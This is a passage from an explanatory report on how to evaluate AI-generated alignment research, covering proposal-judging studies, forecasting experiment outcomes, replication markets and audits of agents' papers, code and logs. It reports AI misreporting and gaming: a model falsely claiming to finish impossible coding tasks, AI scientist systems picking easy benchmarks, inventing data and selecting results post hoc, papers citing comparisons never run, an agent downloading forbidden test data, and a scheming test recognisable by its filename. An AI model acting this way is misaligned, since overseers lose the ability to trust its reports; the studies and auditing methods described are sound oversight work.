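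Swapping the order of the two proposals changed some models' probabilities by as much as 25 points on average. Part of this was ordinary inconsistency, because a model's answers also varied when it saw the same pair twice in the same order. Models that were more sensitive to order tended to be less accurate, even though averaging over both orders should have removed any direct advantage.

The models also gave too much weight to whether a proposal answered its question. Their instructions were to ignore this, since all the proposals answered their questions well enough. On pairs of proposals written for the same question, 42% of the models' explanations relied mainly on this criterion. Hiding the question raised five leading models' scores on these pairs by an average of 17 percentage points, but there were only 18 such pairs, and Fable 5 still reached only 47%, up from 31%. On pairs written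 for different questions, Fable 5 did better with the questions visible (69%) than hidden (61%).

A model's judgment of novelty may be more useful than its overall verdict. Baig and colleagues asked five models which proposal in each pair was more important and which was newer. The models' importance judgments closely matched their own overall preferences but correlated at only 0.07 to 0.23 with the researchers' choices. Their novelty judgments correlated at 0.36 to 0.51 with the researchers' choices but had almost no bearing on the models' overall preferences. This pattern needs to be confirmed on new proposals, because Baig and colleagues noticed it in the same 92 pairs. It also doesn't show that the newer proposals would have worked better.

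The gap between people and models is hard to interpret. In the online discussion of *TASTE*, a reader objected that the researchers could talk to each other and the models could not. One of its creators replied that a capable model should benefit more from extra reasoning than from a staged conversation, but agreed it was fairer to conclude that models did worse than pairs of researchers did after discussion. Another reader thought neither the researchers nor the models had enough time or information to form a considered opinion, since Fable 5 wrote relatively little and could not search the web.

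### What agreement between experts leaves out

Baig and colleagues compared opinions with other opinions and did not run the proposed experiments. If all ten researchers overrate the same fashionable technique, a model that also overrates it will score well.

The 92 pairs are also easier than the choices a funder usually faces, because Baig and colleagues selected them for clear preferences. We therefore cannot assume that experts would choose correctly 77% of the time between typical proposals. On unselected pairs, researchers agreed 53% of the time. The test also does not show whether experts can pick out exceptional work, since only 20 of the 1,071 scores they gave were 5s, and 86% were 3 or lower.

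*TastyBench* (2025) ranks papers by how quickly they gain citations instead of by expert opinion. This at least measures something that happens after publication, but it reflects the field's tastes instead of the experts' shared tastes.

In December 2025, Baig and colleagues chose two of 40 AI-written proposals and entered them in a real selection round for the same fellowship. The selectors were not looking for AI-written proposals, and none of them noticed that an AI had written these two. One came last of 74, which suggests that reviewers can reject weak AI work without recognising its source. The other came 37th, which is harder to interpret because nobody knows whether the proposal was good or only looked good to people with up to half an hour to read it.

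### Rating arguments instead of conclusions

Much alignment research consists of arguments that no experiment can settle. In *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) asked researchers to judge individual objections to a position rather than whether the position was right. Two philosophers who disagree about whether utilitarianism is true may still agree that an objection to it is serious.

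The original dataset contains 951 objections to positions on subjects including AI safety, ethics and decision theory. Raters score each objection from 0 to 1 on several qualities, including centrality and strength. Centrality measures how much the position would be weakened if the claims the objection disputes were false, and strength measures how far the objection refutes those claims. Multiplying the two scores gives the share of the position that the objection refutes.

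For example, a position might be that X and Y each have an independent 50% chance of being true, and that either would make Z true, so Z has a 75% chance. Refuting X would lower that chance to 50%, a third less, so an objection to X has a centrality of about 0.33. If the objection halves the probability of X, its strength is 0.5, and the product of centrality and strength is about 0.17. Raters often divided the credit between the two differently, so Cooper and colleagues compare only the products.

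Raters also score whether the objection's claims are true, whether its meaning is clear, and how much of it is padding, and they give it an overall score.

One position in the dataset is an argument meant to derive a moral conclusion from purely factual premises. Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie ought to marry Madeline, and all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, so Bertie ought to marry Madeline. One objection is that the first premise already contains an "ought". This is wrong, though it sounds right, because the premise is only about what she believes. Three raters gave this objection overall scores of 0, 0 and 0.05, while Claude Opus 4 gave it 0.9. A better objection is that the moral claim comes in through the second premise, which implies that her moral beliefs are true. The raters gave that objection between 0.95 and 1.

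To test consistency, four to six people independently rated up to 52 objections and then discussed them for seven to eight hours. They were to change a rating only in response to an argument, not because others disagreed. Cooper and colleagues measured how far each person's ratings were from the group's final average, with 0 meaning identical. The distances ranged from 0.081 to 0.127 before the discussion and from 0.058 to 0.069 after it. GPT-5, the best model at the time, had a distance of 0.169. Some of the decrease among people was inevitable because each person's final ratings were part of the average. Even so, raters who held opposite views on an objection's conclusion sometimes agreed closely about its strength.

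Much of the improvement may not require a meeting. Emery Cooper, who rated almost the whole dataset, rechecked most of those ratings before seeing other people's. The recheck reduced the distance between Cooper's ratings and the final average from 0.123 to 0.077. Cooper could consult AI ratings during the recheck but found that they added little to a second reading.

The largest source of persistent disagreement was what a text meant. Vague AI-written objections were especially hard to judge because a knowledgeable reader could read into them a good argument that might not be there. Some contained a correct point followed by an example that showed no understanding of it. Reviewers who supply the missing reasoning themselves will rate empty objections too highly.

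*Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, August 2026) presents a new measure made up of three tests. The first, weighted 60%, is judging objections, and uses an enlarged version of the dataset with 1,461 objections and 2,140 ratings. The second, weighted 20%, tests logical consistency and checks, for example, that a model never rates "A and B" as more probable than A alone. The third, also weighted 20%, consists of multiple-choice questions on decision theory, many of them about how a model should act when others can predict its behaviour.

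Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, explains that the score for the objections is the correlation between a model's overall ratings and the experts' average, multiplied by 100. Because the experts' ratings are noisy, a perfect judge would score only about 85. The highest realistic score on the whole index is therefore 0.6 × 85 + 0.4 × 100 = 91. Opus 5 led with 73.6, and scores had risen steadily since late 2024.

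The same model was close to chance at predicting researchers' preferences in TASTE. One possible reason is that an argument can mostly be judged from its text, whereas judging a proposal requires predicting what an experiment will find and whether anyone will need the answer. Carlsmith expects conceptual research to be harder to evaluate than empirical research. That may well be true of finished work, but an empirical proposal has no results to check yet.

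Differences between the tests may also explain the contrast. In the original dataset, AI-written objections were weak more often than others, and the researchers' own long objections were almost always strong, so a model could do well partly by recognising style. One AI system wrote all the TASTE proposals in the same format, which makes style less informative. The TASTE score is also too imprecise to support a firm conclusion about one model.

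### A procedure for scoring proposals

These results support the following procedure for a batch of AI-written proposals:

1. Tell reviewers what decision their scores will inform and how to weigh importance, feasibility and novelty. Put all the proposals in the same format and hide who or what wrote them.
2. Have two researchers who know the subject score each proposal alone, giving a confidence level and their main reason. Ask them to credit only what the text says, and to reread it before they see anyone else's score.
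3. Let the two discuss their differences. They should change a score only if they can name the fact or argument that changed their mind, and keep a record of the original.
4. Act on a preference only if the reviewer is still strongly confident and the scores are at least two points apart. Treat other pairs as ties.
5. Give some of the same proposals to a second pair who have not spoken to the first. If the two pairs agree about half the time, the scores are not a sound basis for choosing.
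6. Use AI models to look for earlier work and for passages that a reviewer may have misread. If a model also compares proposals, show it both orders, and hide the question when both proposals answer the same one.

On the TASTE timetable, four researchers would need a total of 90 hours to score 135 proposals, which would cost $13,500 at the $150 an hour that Chen and colleagues paid human researchers. The TASTE reviewers were strongly confident in only about a fifth of their preferences after discussion, so the procedure will leave most comparisons undecided. For those, a cheap pilot experiment will probably be more informative than another round of scoring, especially when reviewers disagree about whether a technique will work.

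## Forecasting results before the experiments are run

When two reviewers disagree about whether a method will work, each can state a probability and wait for the experiment. If a reviewer forecasts that the method will halve a model's sycophantic answers on a particular test, running the test will show whether the forecast was right, whereas reviewers may never settle whether a proposal is excellent. In Chen and colleagues' system, training a model takes about thirty minutes, so a reviewer could check a forecast the same day. Larger experiments take weeks, which is still far quicker than waiting for citations.

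A common way to grade a forecast is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A 70% forecast that a method will work scores 0.09 if it works and 0.49 if it fails, while someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

### Rated ideas and executed ideas

Reviewers who rate a proposal by reading it implicitly forecast its results, and two linked studies tested how accurate these forecasts are. In the first, *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) asked 49 researchers for one idea each on new ways of prompting language models. An AI agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet supplied two more sets of 49 ideas on the same topics. The AI chose the best ideas for one set, and a researcher chose them for the other. A language model rewrote all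 the ideas in one style, and 79 reviewers then rated them without knowing their source, writing 298 reviews.

The reviewers rated the AI ideas more novel, with an average of 5.64 out of 10 against 4.84 for the human ideas. Their overall scores correlated strongly with how exciting they found an idea (0.85) but barely with how feasible they thought it was (0.10). They also agreed with each other only slightly more than chance would predict. When Si and colleagues split the reviewers into two groups and compared which ideas each put near the top and bottom, the groups matched 56% of the time, against 50% for guessing.

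In the second study, *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) recruited 43 researchers to carry out randomly assigned ideas, 19 from people and 24 from the AI. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours on each idea. They could change details such as the dataset but not the method, and they wrote up the results as a short paper. A panel of 58 reviewers then rated the finished projects, again without knowing whether the ideas came from people or the AI. The table shows the average scores out of 10.

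| | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

Scores for the AI ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on all four measures. The AI ideas also finished with lower scores, but with only 43 projects, that difference could be due to chance.

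Many reviewers had rated the proposals assuming the experiments would succeed. One wrote that an idea would be exciting enough to publish if it brought significant improvements. Once there were results, reviewers could check for such improvements, and they also noticed missing comparisons and heavy computing requirements. Changes to the proposed experiments explain little of the drop. Six AI ideas had called for studies with human raters, which the researchers replaced with automatic scoring, but leaving out those six did not alter the conclusions. The way the agent selected ideas may have contributed. It generated 4,000 ideas per topic, mostly duplicates, and a language model selected from them by comparison, which probably favours ideas that look good as proposals.

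A reviewer who reads human and AI proposals side by side should therefore expect to overrate the AI ones. The reviewer's ranking within each group may not be much use either. The correlation between overall scores before and after execution was −0.09 for AI ideas and 0.16 for human ideas. The samples are too small to rule out a moderate relationship, since the 95% interval for the AI ideas runs from roughly −0.5 to 0.3. The AI ideas also came from a 2024 model and covered only prompting, and the scores after execution were still opinions, though better informed.

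One remedy is to ask reviewers for two numbers, the probability that the method will work and its value if it does. Suppose one proposal has a 20% chance of producing something worth 10 points and another has a 70% chance of producing something worth 4. The first is more exciting, but its expected value is 2 points, compared with 2.8 for the second. Reviewers can check only the probability against the experiment's result, so it helps to record it separately.

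### Language models that predict which idea wins

Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, tested whether a model could make such predictions. They took pairs of competing methods from conference papers, such as two ways of jailbreaking a chatbot, and removed the results from the descriptions. The model had to predict which method won on more of the paper's benchmarks. Each pair had at least three benchmarks. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 pairs and gave it a tool that finds and summarises related papers. They tested it on another 1,585 pairs, which human annotators had checked.

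The system was right 77% of the time. Without fine-tuning, GPT-4.1 scored about 52%, and other leading models of the time did little better. Training the model to write out its reasoning first did not improve its results, so the version that worked outputs a prediction without an explanation. A reviewer could use it to decide what to test first, but not to learn what is wrong with a proposal.

Twenty-five NLP researchers (specialists in AI that processes language) also judged 45 of the pairs, with five researchers judging each pair. Their majority verdict was right 48.9% of the time, compared with 64.4% for the system. When Wen and colleagues counted only the most accurate researcher on each topic, chosen after the fact, human accuracy rose to 60%. The system beat the majority by seven pairs out of 45, so the size of its advantage is very uncertain. However, the system faced a stricter rule,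 since its answer counted only if it chose the same method when the order was reversed.

A model might appear to forecast a result that was in its training data or search results. To prevent this, every test pair included at least one method published after June 1, 2024, when GPT-4.1's training data ended, and the search tool could retrieve only papers from before that date.

The system might also rely on superficial cues. Both methods in a pair came from the same paper, and researchers rarely publish a new method that loses to the old one, so a model could do well by always choosing the newer one. But the system was about as accurate when the older method had won. Adding the names of famous laboratories to the losing descriptions did not mislead it either. Wen and colleagues had a language model suggest other shortcuts, such as a preference for more specialised methods, and kept 289 that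 they could test. Accuracy averaged 81% on pairs where the shortcut pointed to the right answer and 69% where it didn't. The system may rely on some of these cues, but it clearly doesn't rely on them alone.

The hardest test used unpublished projects from Si and colleagues' execution study, so no model could have seen them. The system predicted whether each idea would beat its baseline and was right on 21 of 33 (63.6%). Random guessing would do at least that well about 8% of the time. The result is promising on the kind of question a funder faces, but the test needs repeating with several hundred ideas.

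A follow-up, *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026), reports that small fine-tuned models can match or beat leading general ones at comparing ideas. It covers only language tasks and does not establish how much such a model would help a team that generates and selects ideas.

### Choosing the next experiment

Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, measured how well AI models run many experiments and learn from each, rather than forecast one experiment at a time. They wrote eight open-ended AI research tasks, including choosing training data and making a model resist adversarial prompts. The model under test, called the Researcher, decides which experiments to run and interprets the results. A separate agent, the same one in every run, writes the code so that programming skill doesn't decide the outcome. Each run has 40 hours on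 one graphics processor, and its final score comes from test data that the Researcher never sees.

The 24 human experts worked under the same conditions, at least two to a task, and the best attempt on each task became the standard. A model's compute multiplier is the computing time the expert needed to reach a given score divided by the time the model needed. If the expert needed 40 hours and the model needed 20, the multiplier is 2.

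Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. The interval is wide because results varied greatly between tasks. Opus 5.5 refused one of the eight tasks, but scoring everyone on the other seven gave nearly the same multiplier. An average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert, including salary.

Forecasting is part of this skill, since a researcher who can predict a result doesn't need to use computing time on it. Jaffe and Sherburn also asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from the earlier runs. Repeating the previous experiment's score as the prediction gave an error of 0.61 on their scale, and random variation between runs meant that no method could get below about 0.21. The best models closed about half of the gap between those two figures.

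The tasks were much tidier than most alignment research. Jaffe and Sherburn chose the problems, and each came with a fast and reliable score. When they withheld the scoring method on four tasks, Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. The drop was not statistically significant, and the experts it was compared with could see their scores. Still, it suggests that some of the advantage depends on a clear measure of success, which hard-to-supervise tasks lack. An AI labelled 540 of the models' final submissions by originality and found none with a wholly new component. The models were also not good at telling real improvements from noise. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed, whereas the experts with the strongest runs began by measuring how much scores varied by chance.

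On those four tasks with scores visible, Opus 5.0 was roughly level with the best experts, but it was near chance when Baig and colleagues asked it to predict researchers' preferences between alignment proposals. These results are compatible because TasteVal fixes the goal, while researchers comparing proposals also ask whether the goal matters. A model might correctly estimate that one method has an 80% chance of slightly reducing sycophancy and another a 20% chance of exposing hidden deception, and still fail to predict which a researcher would rather fund. An agent running experiments can also recover from a poor choice after seeing the result, whereas a judge of proposals has only one guess and no results to correct it.

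The researchers may also be wrong about what will work. The experts in Wen and colleagues' study did no better than chance at predicting winners, so even a perfect predictor would often have disagreed with them. Low agreement with expert preferences is therefore weak evidence that a model can't run good experiments. A high TasteVal score also isn't enough reason to let a model choose which safety problems to work on.

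### Judges trained on citations

Some developers train judges on citations instead, because citation data are plentiful. Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, assembled 720,341 pairs of papers from the same field and period, in which one paper had significantly more citations than the other. Their judge predicts from the titles and abstracts which paper has more citations. Training raised the accuracy of a 30-billion-parameter model from 69.7% to 82.7%, and it scored 83.1% on papers from 2025, after its training period. It also usually identified which of two papers had received higher review scores or more attention online.

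This is good evidence that models can learn what researchers like. But a published abstract usually reports the results, so the judge is not forecasting whether an experiment will succeed. In one example, the judge favours a new training algorithm over a method for generating training data, partly because algorithms tend to stay in use while data methods change quickly. That is a sensible way to predict citations, but it doesn't help predict whether either method works.

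The judge also inherits the faults of citation counts. It can reward popular but false findings and, as Tong and colleagues acknowledge, miss papers whose influence comes late. It would probably have favoured work on sparse autoencoders in 2024, when they were popular.

The faults matter more when developers use the judge to train other models. Tong and colleagues rewarded a second model for proposing ideas that their judge rated highly. Its ideas beat those of the untrained version in 81.5% of comparisons, but three other AI models made those comparisons and nobody carried out the ideas. The AI ideas in Si and colleagues' study also looked better than the alternatives until researchers carried them out.

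Models did much worse at predicting citations in *TastyBench*, which ranked 38 papers on reinforcement learning for language models by how fast they gained citations in their first 15 months. Leading models of late 2025 predicted the order poorly from summaries that left out the results. The task was harder than Tong and colleagues' because the models had no special training and the papers differed less, as all were on one narrow subject and had at least 20 citations. *TastyBench* adds that citation speed may reflect an author's prestige or access to computing power, and that almost no failed experiments appear among published papers. It also had no human scores for comparison.

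The preferences a judge learns depend on its training target. *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (2026) proposes training on where papers were published and how prestigious the journal was. A judge trained that way learns what editors accept, which, like citations, doesn't measure whether a result is true.

### Betting on replications

Social scientists have tested forecasts against experiments for longer than AI researchers have. In a replication market, people trade contracts that pay, for example, $1 if a repeat of a published study succeeds. Someone who thinks success is 70% likely will buy at 55 cents, which pushes up the price. The final price serves as the group's estimate of the probability of success.

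*Predicting replicability* (Gordon, Viganola and colleagues, 2021) pooled the forecasts from four such projects. If any price above 50 cents counts as a prediction of success, the markets correctly predicted 76 of 104 replications (73%), according to *Using prediction markets to predict the outcomes*. Simple surveys correctly predicted 68 of 103 (66%).

The largest recent test came from SCORE, a programme funded by the American defence research agency DARPA. It involved 865 researchers and sampled 3,900 social and behavioural science papers, according to PAA's *Collection of Papers Reporting SCORE Outcomes* (2026). Jones (2026), who covered the programme for *Nature*, reports that people predicted replications with 76% to 78% accuracy at best. The computer programs SCORE tested did badly, though newer AI systems do far better. In the programme's replication study, *Investigating the replicability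 of the social and behavioural sciences*, 151 of 274 claims replicated, so a forecaster who expected every claim to replicate would have been right about 55% of the time.

Other results are more modest. In *Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes*, Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues (2026) found that the correlation with replication results was 0.43 for market prices and 0.26 for surveys. They conclude that people learn much more from running a replication than from a forecast. In *How Replicable Are Statistically Significant Findings?* (2026), markets were too optimistic about replication, and their Brier score of 0.220 was only a little better than the 0.25 for answering 50% every time. A purely statistical estimate of each study's chance of replicating scored 0.216 at very little cost.

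Markets are also more trouble to run than surveys, because they require recruiting traders and paying out winnings. The extra effort may add little, since average survey answers for 41 studies had a correlation of 0.90 with market prices in *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market*. A funder with a few knowledgeable reviewers can reasonably start by asking each privately for a probability and averaging the answers. AI forecasters could join the reviewers. In *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability*, Chakravorti and colleagues (2026) report that markets combining people with AI agents matched or beat markets of AI agents alone, with a few exceptions.

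Even a good forecast of replication covers only one kind of reliability. SCORE also checked whether other researchers could reproduce a result from the original data, and whether it held up under a different analysis. Its measures of credibility were only weakly related to one another, according to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility*.

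Whether a forecast is worth paying for depends on how much the experiment costs. Wen and colleagues paid their experts $50 each, or about $28 per pair of ideas. Si and colleagues paid their researchers $20 an hour and a $600 bonus, or about $2,660 for each idea they carried out, before computing costs. At that ratio, even a slightly informative forecast could save money. But a method from Chen and colleagues' automated system costs about $32 to produce and test, so rerunning the experiment is usually the better way to check a doubtful result. Forecasts are more useful for deciding which methods to test on a large model or with human participants.

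### A forecast question for an alignment method

"Will this method make models more honest?" is a poor forecast question because people could argue about the answer indefinitely. A usable question for one of the sycophancy methods might read as follows:

> An evaluator outside the project will train the named open model five times with the method's published code and settings, each time with a different random seed. Will the five models, on average, close at least 30% of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score on a sycophancy test the method's developer has not seen, while losing no more than two percentage points on a named test of general ability? The evaluator will publish the answer by January 31, 2027. If the code does not run after two working days of effort, the answer is no.

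If the untrained model resists pressure 60% of the time, the threshold is 72%. The funder should set this threshold at the point where the decision would change, for example the smallest improvement that would justify a trial on a larger model. Averaging five runs makes a lucky result less likely, and the second condition rules out a method that reduces sycophancy by making the model worse at everything else. The evaluator must have nothing to gain from either answer. Without the rule about broken code, the least reliable methods would drop out of the record.

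Reviewers should give their probabilities before anyone runs the test, starting from the base rate. If one method in ten usually passes, a forecaster who always says 10% will have an average Brier score of 0.09 without reading any papers. A reviewer who scores 0.15 on those questions does better than someone who always says 50%, who would score 0.25, but worse than the forecaster who only uses the base rate. Accuracy is even more misleading here, since always predicting failure would be right 90% of the time.

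The forecasts can also help a funder choose what to test. If every reviewer gives a method a 3% chance of working, the experiment will probably teach the funder little, while a split between 20% and 80% is a good reason to pay for it. The funder should still test a few of the methods that everyone dismisses, because otherwise nobody would discover a blind spot the reviewers share.

Some of the most important claims in alignment don't fit this format. Nobody can settle by January whether an honesty test on today's models will reveal deception in a much more capable successor. Reviewers can forecast narrower results that bear on that question, such as whether the test will detect deception in a current model that an independent team has secretly trained to deceive. If the test fails, they have less reason to trust it on the successor, but a success would not settle whether it will work there.

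## Auditing the paper, the code and the record of the work

Once an AI agent has run an experiment and written it up, a reviewer can audit the result instead of forecasting it. The reviewer compares the paper with the code and the trace log to check whether the agent did what the paper describes and got the numbers it reports.

### An audit in six steps

Suppose a paper reports that a new training method closes half the gap on a sycophancy test. The steps below are ordered roughly from least to most work, so a reviewer can stop as soon as the paper fails one.

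1. State the central claim in one sentence, with the model, the test, the comparison and the size of the effect. This exposes conclusions that are broader than the experiments, such as a claim about honesty that rests on one multiple-choice test. It takes a few minutes.
2. Check the claim against earlier work. The method may be an old one under a new name, or one that others have already tried without success. This step needs a specialist's time, because automated searches often miss the source.
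3. Match the paper to the code. This exposes methods that the agent described but never implemented, and test data that leaked into training. An AI model can do a first pass cheaply, but someone has to check its false alarms.
4. Trace each reported number to a run, which exposes invented, altered or miscopied figures. A program can do most of this if the log links every number to a file.
5. List the runs that the paper leaves out. A good result may be the luckiest of many attempts, as with the resubmitted models in Chen and colleagues' study. Counting runs is quick if the log is complete and impossible if it isn't.
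6. Re-run the decisive experiment, the one without which the central claim fails, using several random seeds. This exposes results that depend on luck, undocumented settings or a falsified log. Five runs of a method from Chen and colleagues' system would take about two and a half hours on one graphics processor. Experiments on large models cost far more.

### Why faults in AI-written work can be harder to see

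Bowkis and colleagues expect reviewers to miss more errors in AI-written research than in human research, partly because training on human approval removes the faults that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss. Human researchers also want approval, but Bowkis and colleagues argue that training puts more pressure on an AI.

Some AI errors may also be unlike human ones, so reviewers don't think to look for them. For example, an agent might save a test for scheming (secretly pursuing a hidden aim) in a file called "scheming_test.py". If the model under test can see the file name, it can recognise the test, and its good behaviour is then weak evidence that it doesn't scheme. A human researcher would be unlikely to make that mistake.

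Developers have shown that current models misreport their work. Bowkis and colleagues cite OpenAI's finding that GPT-5.5 falsely reported completing an impossible coding task in 29% of samples. They also argue, but do not test, that approval training makes the remaining errors harder to find. An experiment could test this by comparing how often reviewers catch human and AI errors of equal severity.

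### Old ideas in new words

In *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) asked 13 experts to examine 50 AI-written proposals and papers on the assumption that the ideas were copied. In 12 cases (24%), the earlier papers' authors confirmed that the AI had reproduced their method step by step or borrowed heavily from it without credit. The figure was 36% when it included cases where Gupta and Pruthi could not reach those authors.

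One of the copied proposals came from Si and colleagues' study of research ideas. It followed a published method for measuring a language model's uncertainty, but renamed the original's "weighted adjacency matrix" a "resonance graph". The reviewers in that study were rating novelty but did not notice the copying.

All 50 documents were AI-written, so the study doesn't show whether people copy less. Telling experts to expect plagiarism may have raised their scores, and in four cases the earlier authors lowered a score by at least two points out of five. But the experts had limited time and may have missed some sources.

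Gupta and Pruthi also had GPT-4o write disguised copies of 480 papers and tested whether software could detect them. Given a copy and its source, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each recognised the copying about 89% of the time. When they had to find the source through an academic search engine, GPT-4o succeeded 69% of the time and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 51%. Turnitin, a commercial plagiarism checker, detected none of the 36 copies it checked.

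The main difficulty is finding the source of a copied method, so a reviewer could ask a specialist to name the closest earlier papers and then have a model compare the methods step by step. A copied method can still work, but a funder who wants new ideas needs to know it was copied, and the earlier paper may report problems that the new one leaves out.

### Four faults in two AI scientist systems

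An AI scientist system takes a research topic, runs experiments and writes a paper. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) tested two open-source systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, for faults that are easy to overlook in the papers they produce.

Luo and colleagues invented a task so that it could not have appeared in the systems' training data. Each item is a row of coloured shapes, and the system has to build a program that learns a hidden rule for accepting or rejecting rows. A rule might require exactly three triangles and a red shape in fourth place. They controlled the rule, the data and the best score an honest method could be expected to get.

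Inappropriate benchmark selection means choosing tests that make a method look better than it is. Luo and colleagues asked AI research systems to choose four of 20 datasets, which were listed in random order under meaningless names. When Agent Laboratory made a choice, it took the first four on the list 82% of the time. The AI Scientist v2 chose roughly evenly across five levels of difficulty when it couldn't see the best previous score on each dataset. When it could, 47% of its choices came from the easiest level, up from 18%.

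Data leakage means that information from the test data reaches the training process. To test for it, Luo and colleagues reversed 20% or 30% of the test labels, so a method without leakage should have scored no more than about 80% or 70%. Neither system trained on the test data. But in five of its 20 runs, The AI Scientist v2 used only part of the data or made up its own, and three of those runs scored 100%. The finished papers did not always disclose this.

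Metric misuse means reporting whichever measure looks best. Luo and colleagues let the systems choose between two equally valid measures, having added extra label errors that lowered the scores on one of them. Neither system consistently picked the measure with the higher scores. Agent Laboratory's choice depended on which measure the instructions listed first, while The AI Scientist v2 often substituted a measure of its own.

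Post-hoc selection bias means trying many experiments and reporting the one with the best test score. Researchers are supposed to choose between methods on separate validation data and use the test data only once, at the end. Luo and colleagues gave two AI research systems five finished experiments each and reversed the test scores, so that the experiment with the worst training and validation results had the best test result. The AI Scientist v2 selected that experiment in 49% of trials, up from 0% before the reversal. Agent Laboratory selected it in 10%, up from 1%.

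Taking the first four datasets on a list is an example of an error unlike those humans make. A reviewer looking for cherry-picking would check whether the datasets were unusually easy and find nothing wrong.

Luo and colleagues then tested whether an AI auditor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, could detect the faults. For each fault they assembled 200 projects, half of which contained it. Where the systems had rarely or never produced a fault, the researchers inserted it themselves. In the table, "caught" is the share of projects with the fault that the auditor flagged, and "false alarms" is the share of projects without it that the auditor flagged.

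| Fault | Paper only: caught | Paper only: false alarms | Paper only: accuracy | With logs and code: caught | With logs and code: false alarms | With logs and code: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark selection | 67% | 52% | 57.5% | 87% | 42% | 72.5% |
| Data leakage | 47% | 56% | 45.5% | 83% | 22% | 80% |
| Metric misuse | 42% | 44% | 49% | 76% | 29% | 73.5% |
| Post-hoc selection | 32% | 25% | 53.5% | 67% | 27% | 70% |
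| Overall | 47% | 44% | 51% | 78% | 30% | 74% |

The auditor did about as well as chance when given only the paper. Adding the logs and code helped with every fault, but the auditor received them together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed.

False alarms are still a serious problem. If the auditor checks a sound paper for all four faults and its mistakes are independent, it will wrongly flag at least one about 77% of the time. A flag is therefore reason to look at a particular part of the code or log, but not enough to reject the paper.

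Reviewers can check code to settle questions about human-written papers too. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) describes a paper in which an AI reviewer suspected data leakage that the text did not disclose. An expert confirmed the leakage in the code, and also found that the researchers had used test results to choose between models.

### Audits of newer agents

The closest 2026 equivalent to a replication is *Beyond the Text*, in which Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026) audited 188 projects from AutoSOTA, an automated research system. They could not check 92 of the projects, mostly because datasets or trained models were missing. In 28 of the other 96, the code did not match the paper. The most common problem was a method that differed substantially from its description (10 projects), followed by leaks of test data or labels (seven).

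Shen and colleagues adapted Luo and colleagues' auditing method to look for these mismatches and ran it with a newer model, GPT-5.4. The adapted method caught all 28 but also flagged 66 of the 68 projects without a mismatch, giving it an accuracy of only 31%. Shen and colleagues' own tool caught 23 of the 28 and raised 16 false alarms. The comparison is somewhat unfair because the older method was designed to find other faults, but it shows that using a newer model is not enough to prevent false alarms.

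The study also shows why an audit should check the code as well as re-run the experiments. Re-running the experiments reproduced the reported numbers in 33 projects, but in eight of them the code did not match the paper. One AutoSOTA project attributed its improvement to a technique other than the one in its code, so anyone building on that explanation would have started from the wrong method.

A failed re-run doesn't always count against the result. In another project, the score came out at 30.66 instead of the reported 32.24 because a file that should have contained a trained model contained a web page. Shen and colleagues recorded that case as blocked, not as a mismatch.

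Fault rates also vary greatly between agents. For *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026), Zhang, Wang and colleagues had three agents write 117 computer science papers, at about $9 each, and compared the papers with the underlying files. Reported results or settings did not match the files in 5% of papers by OpenAI's Codex, 31% by Anthropic's Claude Code and 77% by Moonshot's Kimi Code. Some papers reported comparisons with methods that the agent had never run. Automated reviewers that are given only the manuscript can rate a polished but unsound paper as good research.

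A reviewer who receives many papers from one agent can learn a lot by auditing a random sample thoroughly. If most of the sample fails, checking whether the rest are new or important is probably a waste of time.

### Following a number back to its run

Simple software can reliably detect when a report's numbers don't match the records of the work. Dong (2026), in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, tested a program that compares the numbers in a report with the results file and the run log. It flagged all 49 reports that were inconsistent with these records. It flagged none of the 25 reports in which the same wrong result appeared in all three places, though an AI auditor flagged 23 of those. Passing the program's check shows only that the records agree, so important results still need to be re-run.

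How the log is organised also matters. In *DiscoveryAgent*, Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026) built a research agent that saves every step in a structured record. They altered 25 of 50 claims from its reports to make the results look better, then asked an AI auditor to find the altered ones. They scored the auditor by F1, which combines the share of altered claims found with the share of flags that are correct, and has a maximum of 1. The auditor scored 0.965 with the record and 0.268 with the report alone.

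It did worse on the records of two other agents, where the evidence was harder to find. In one test, the altered report omitted a warning that the agent had used the same data to choose a model and to evaluate it. All three auditors missed the omission because the evidence was scattered across separate experiments.

Queen and colleagues also gave eight people an hour to find errors planted in an AI-written paper. The four who had only the paper and the code found an average of 0.25 planted errors per person. The four who could also question an AI auditor with access to the full record found an average of 3.5. The groups were tiny, and the experiment doesn't show how well the auditor would find mistakes in the research itself, because the planted errors were designed to contradict the code or the record.

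The auditor did find one serious fault that nobody had planted. The research agent had downloaded test data despite instructions not to, and the auditor identified the round in which this happened. Queen and colleagues restored the previous checkpoint and continued with tighter controls. Without checkpoints, they might have had to discard the whole project.

### How well models find errors in manuscripts

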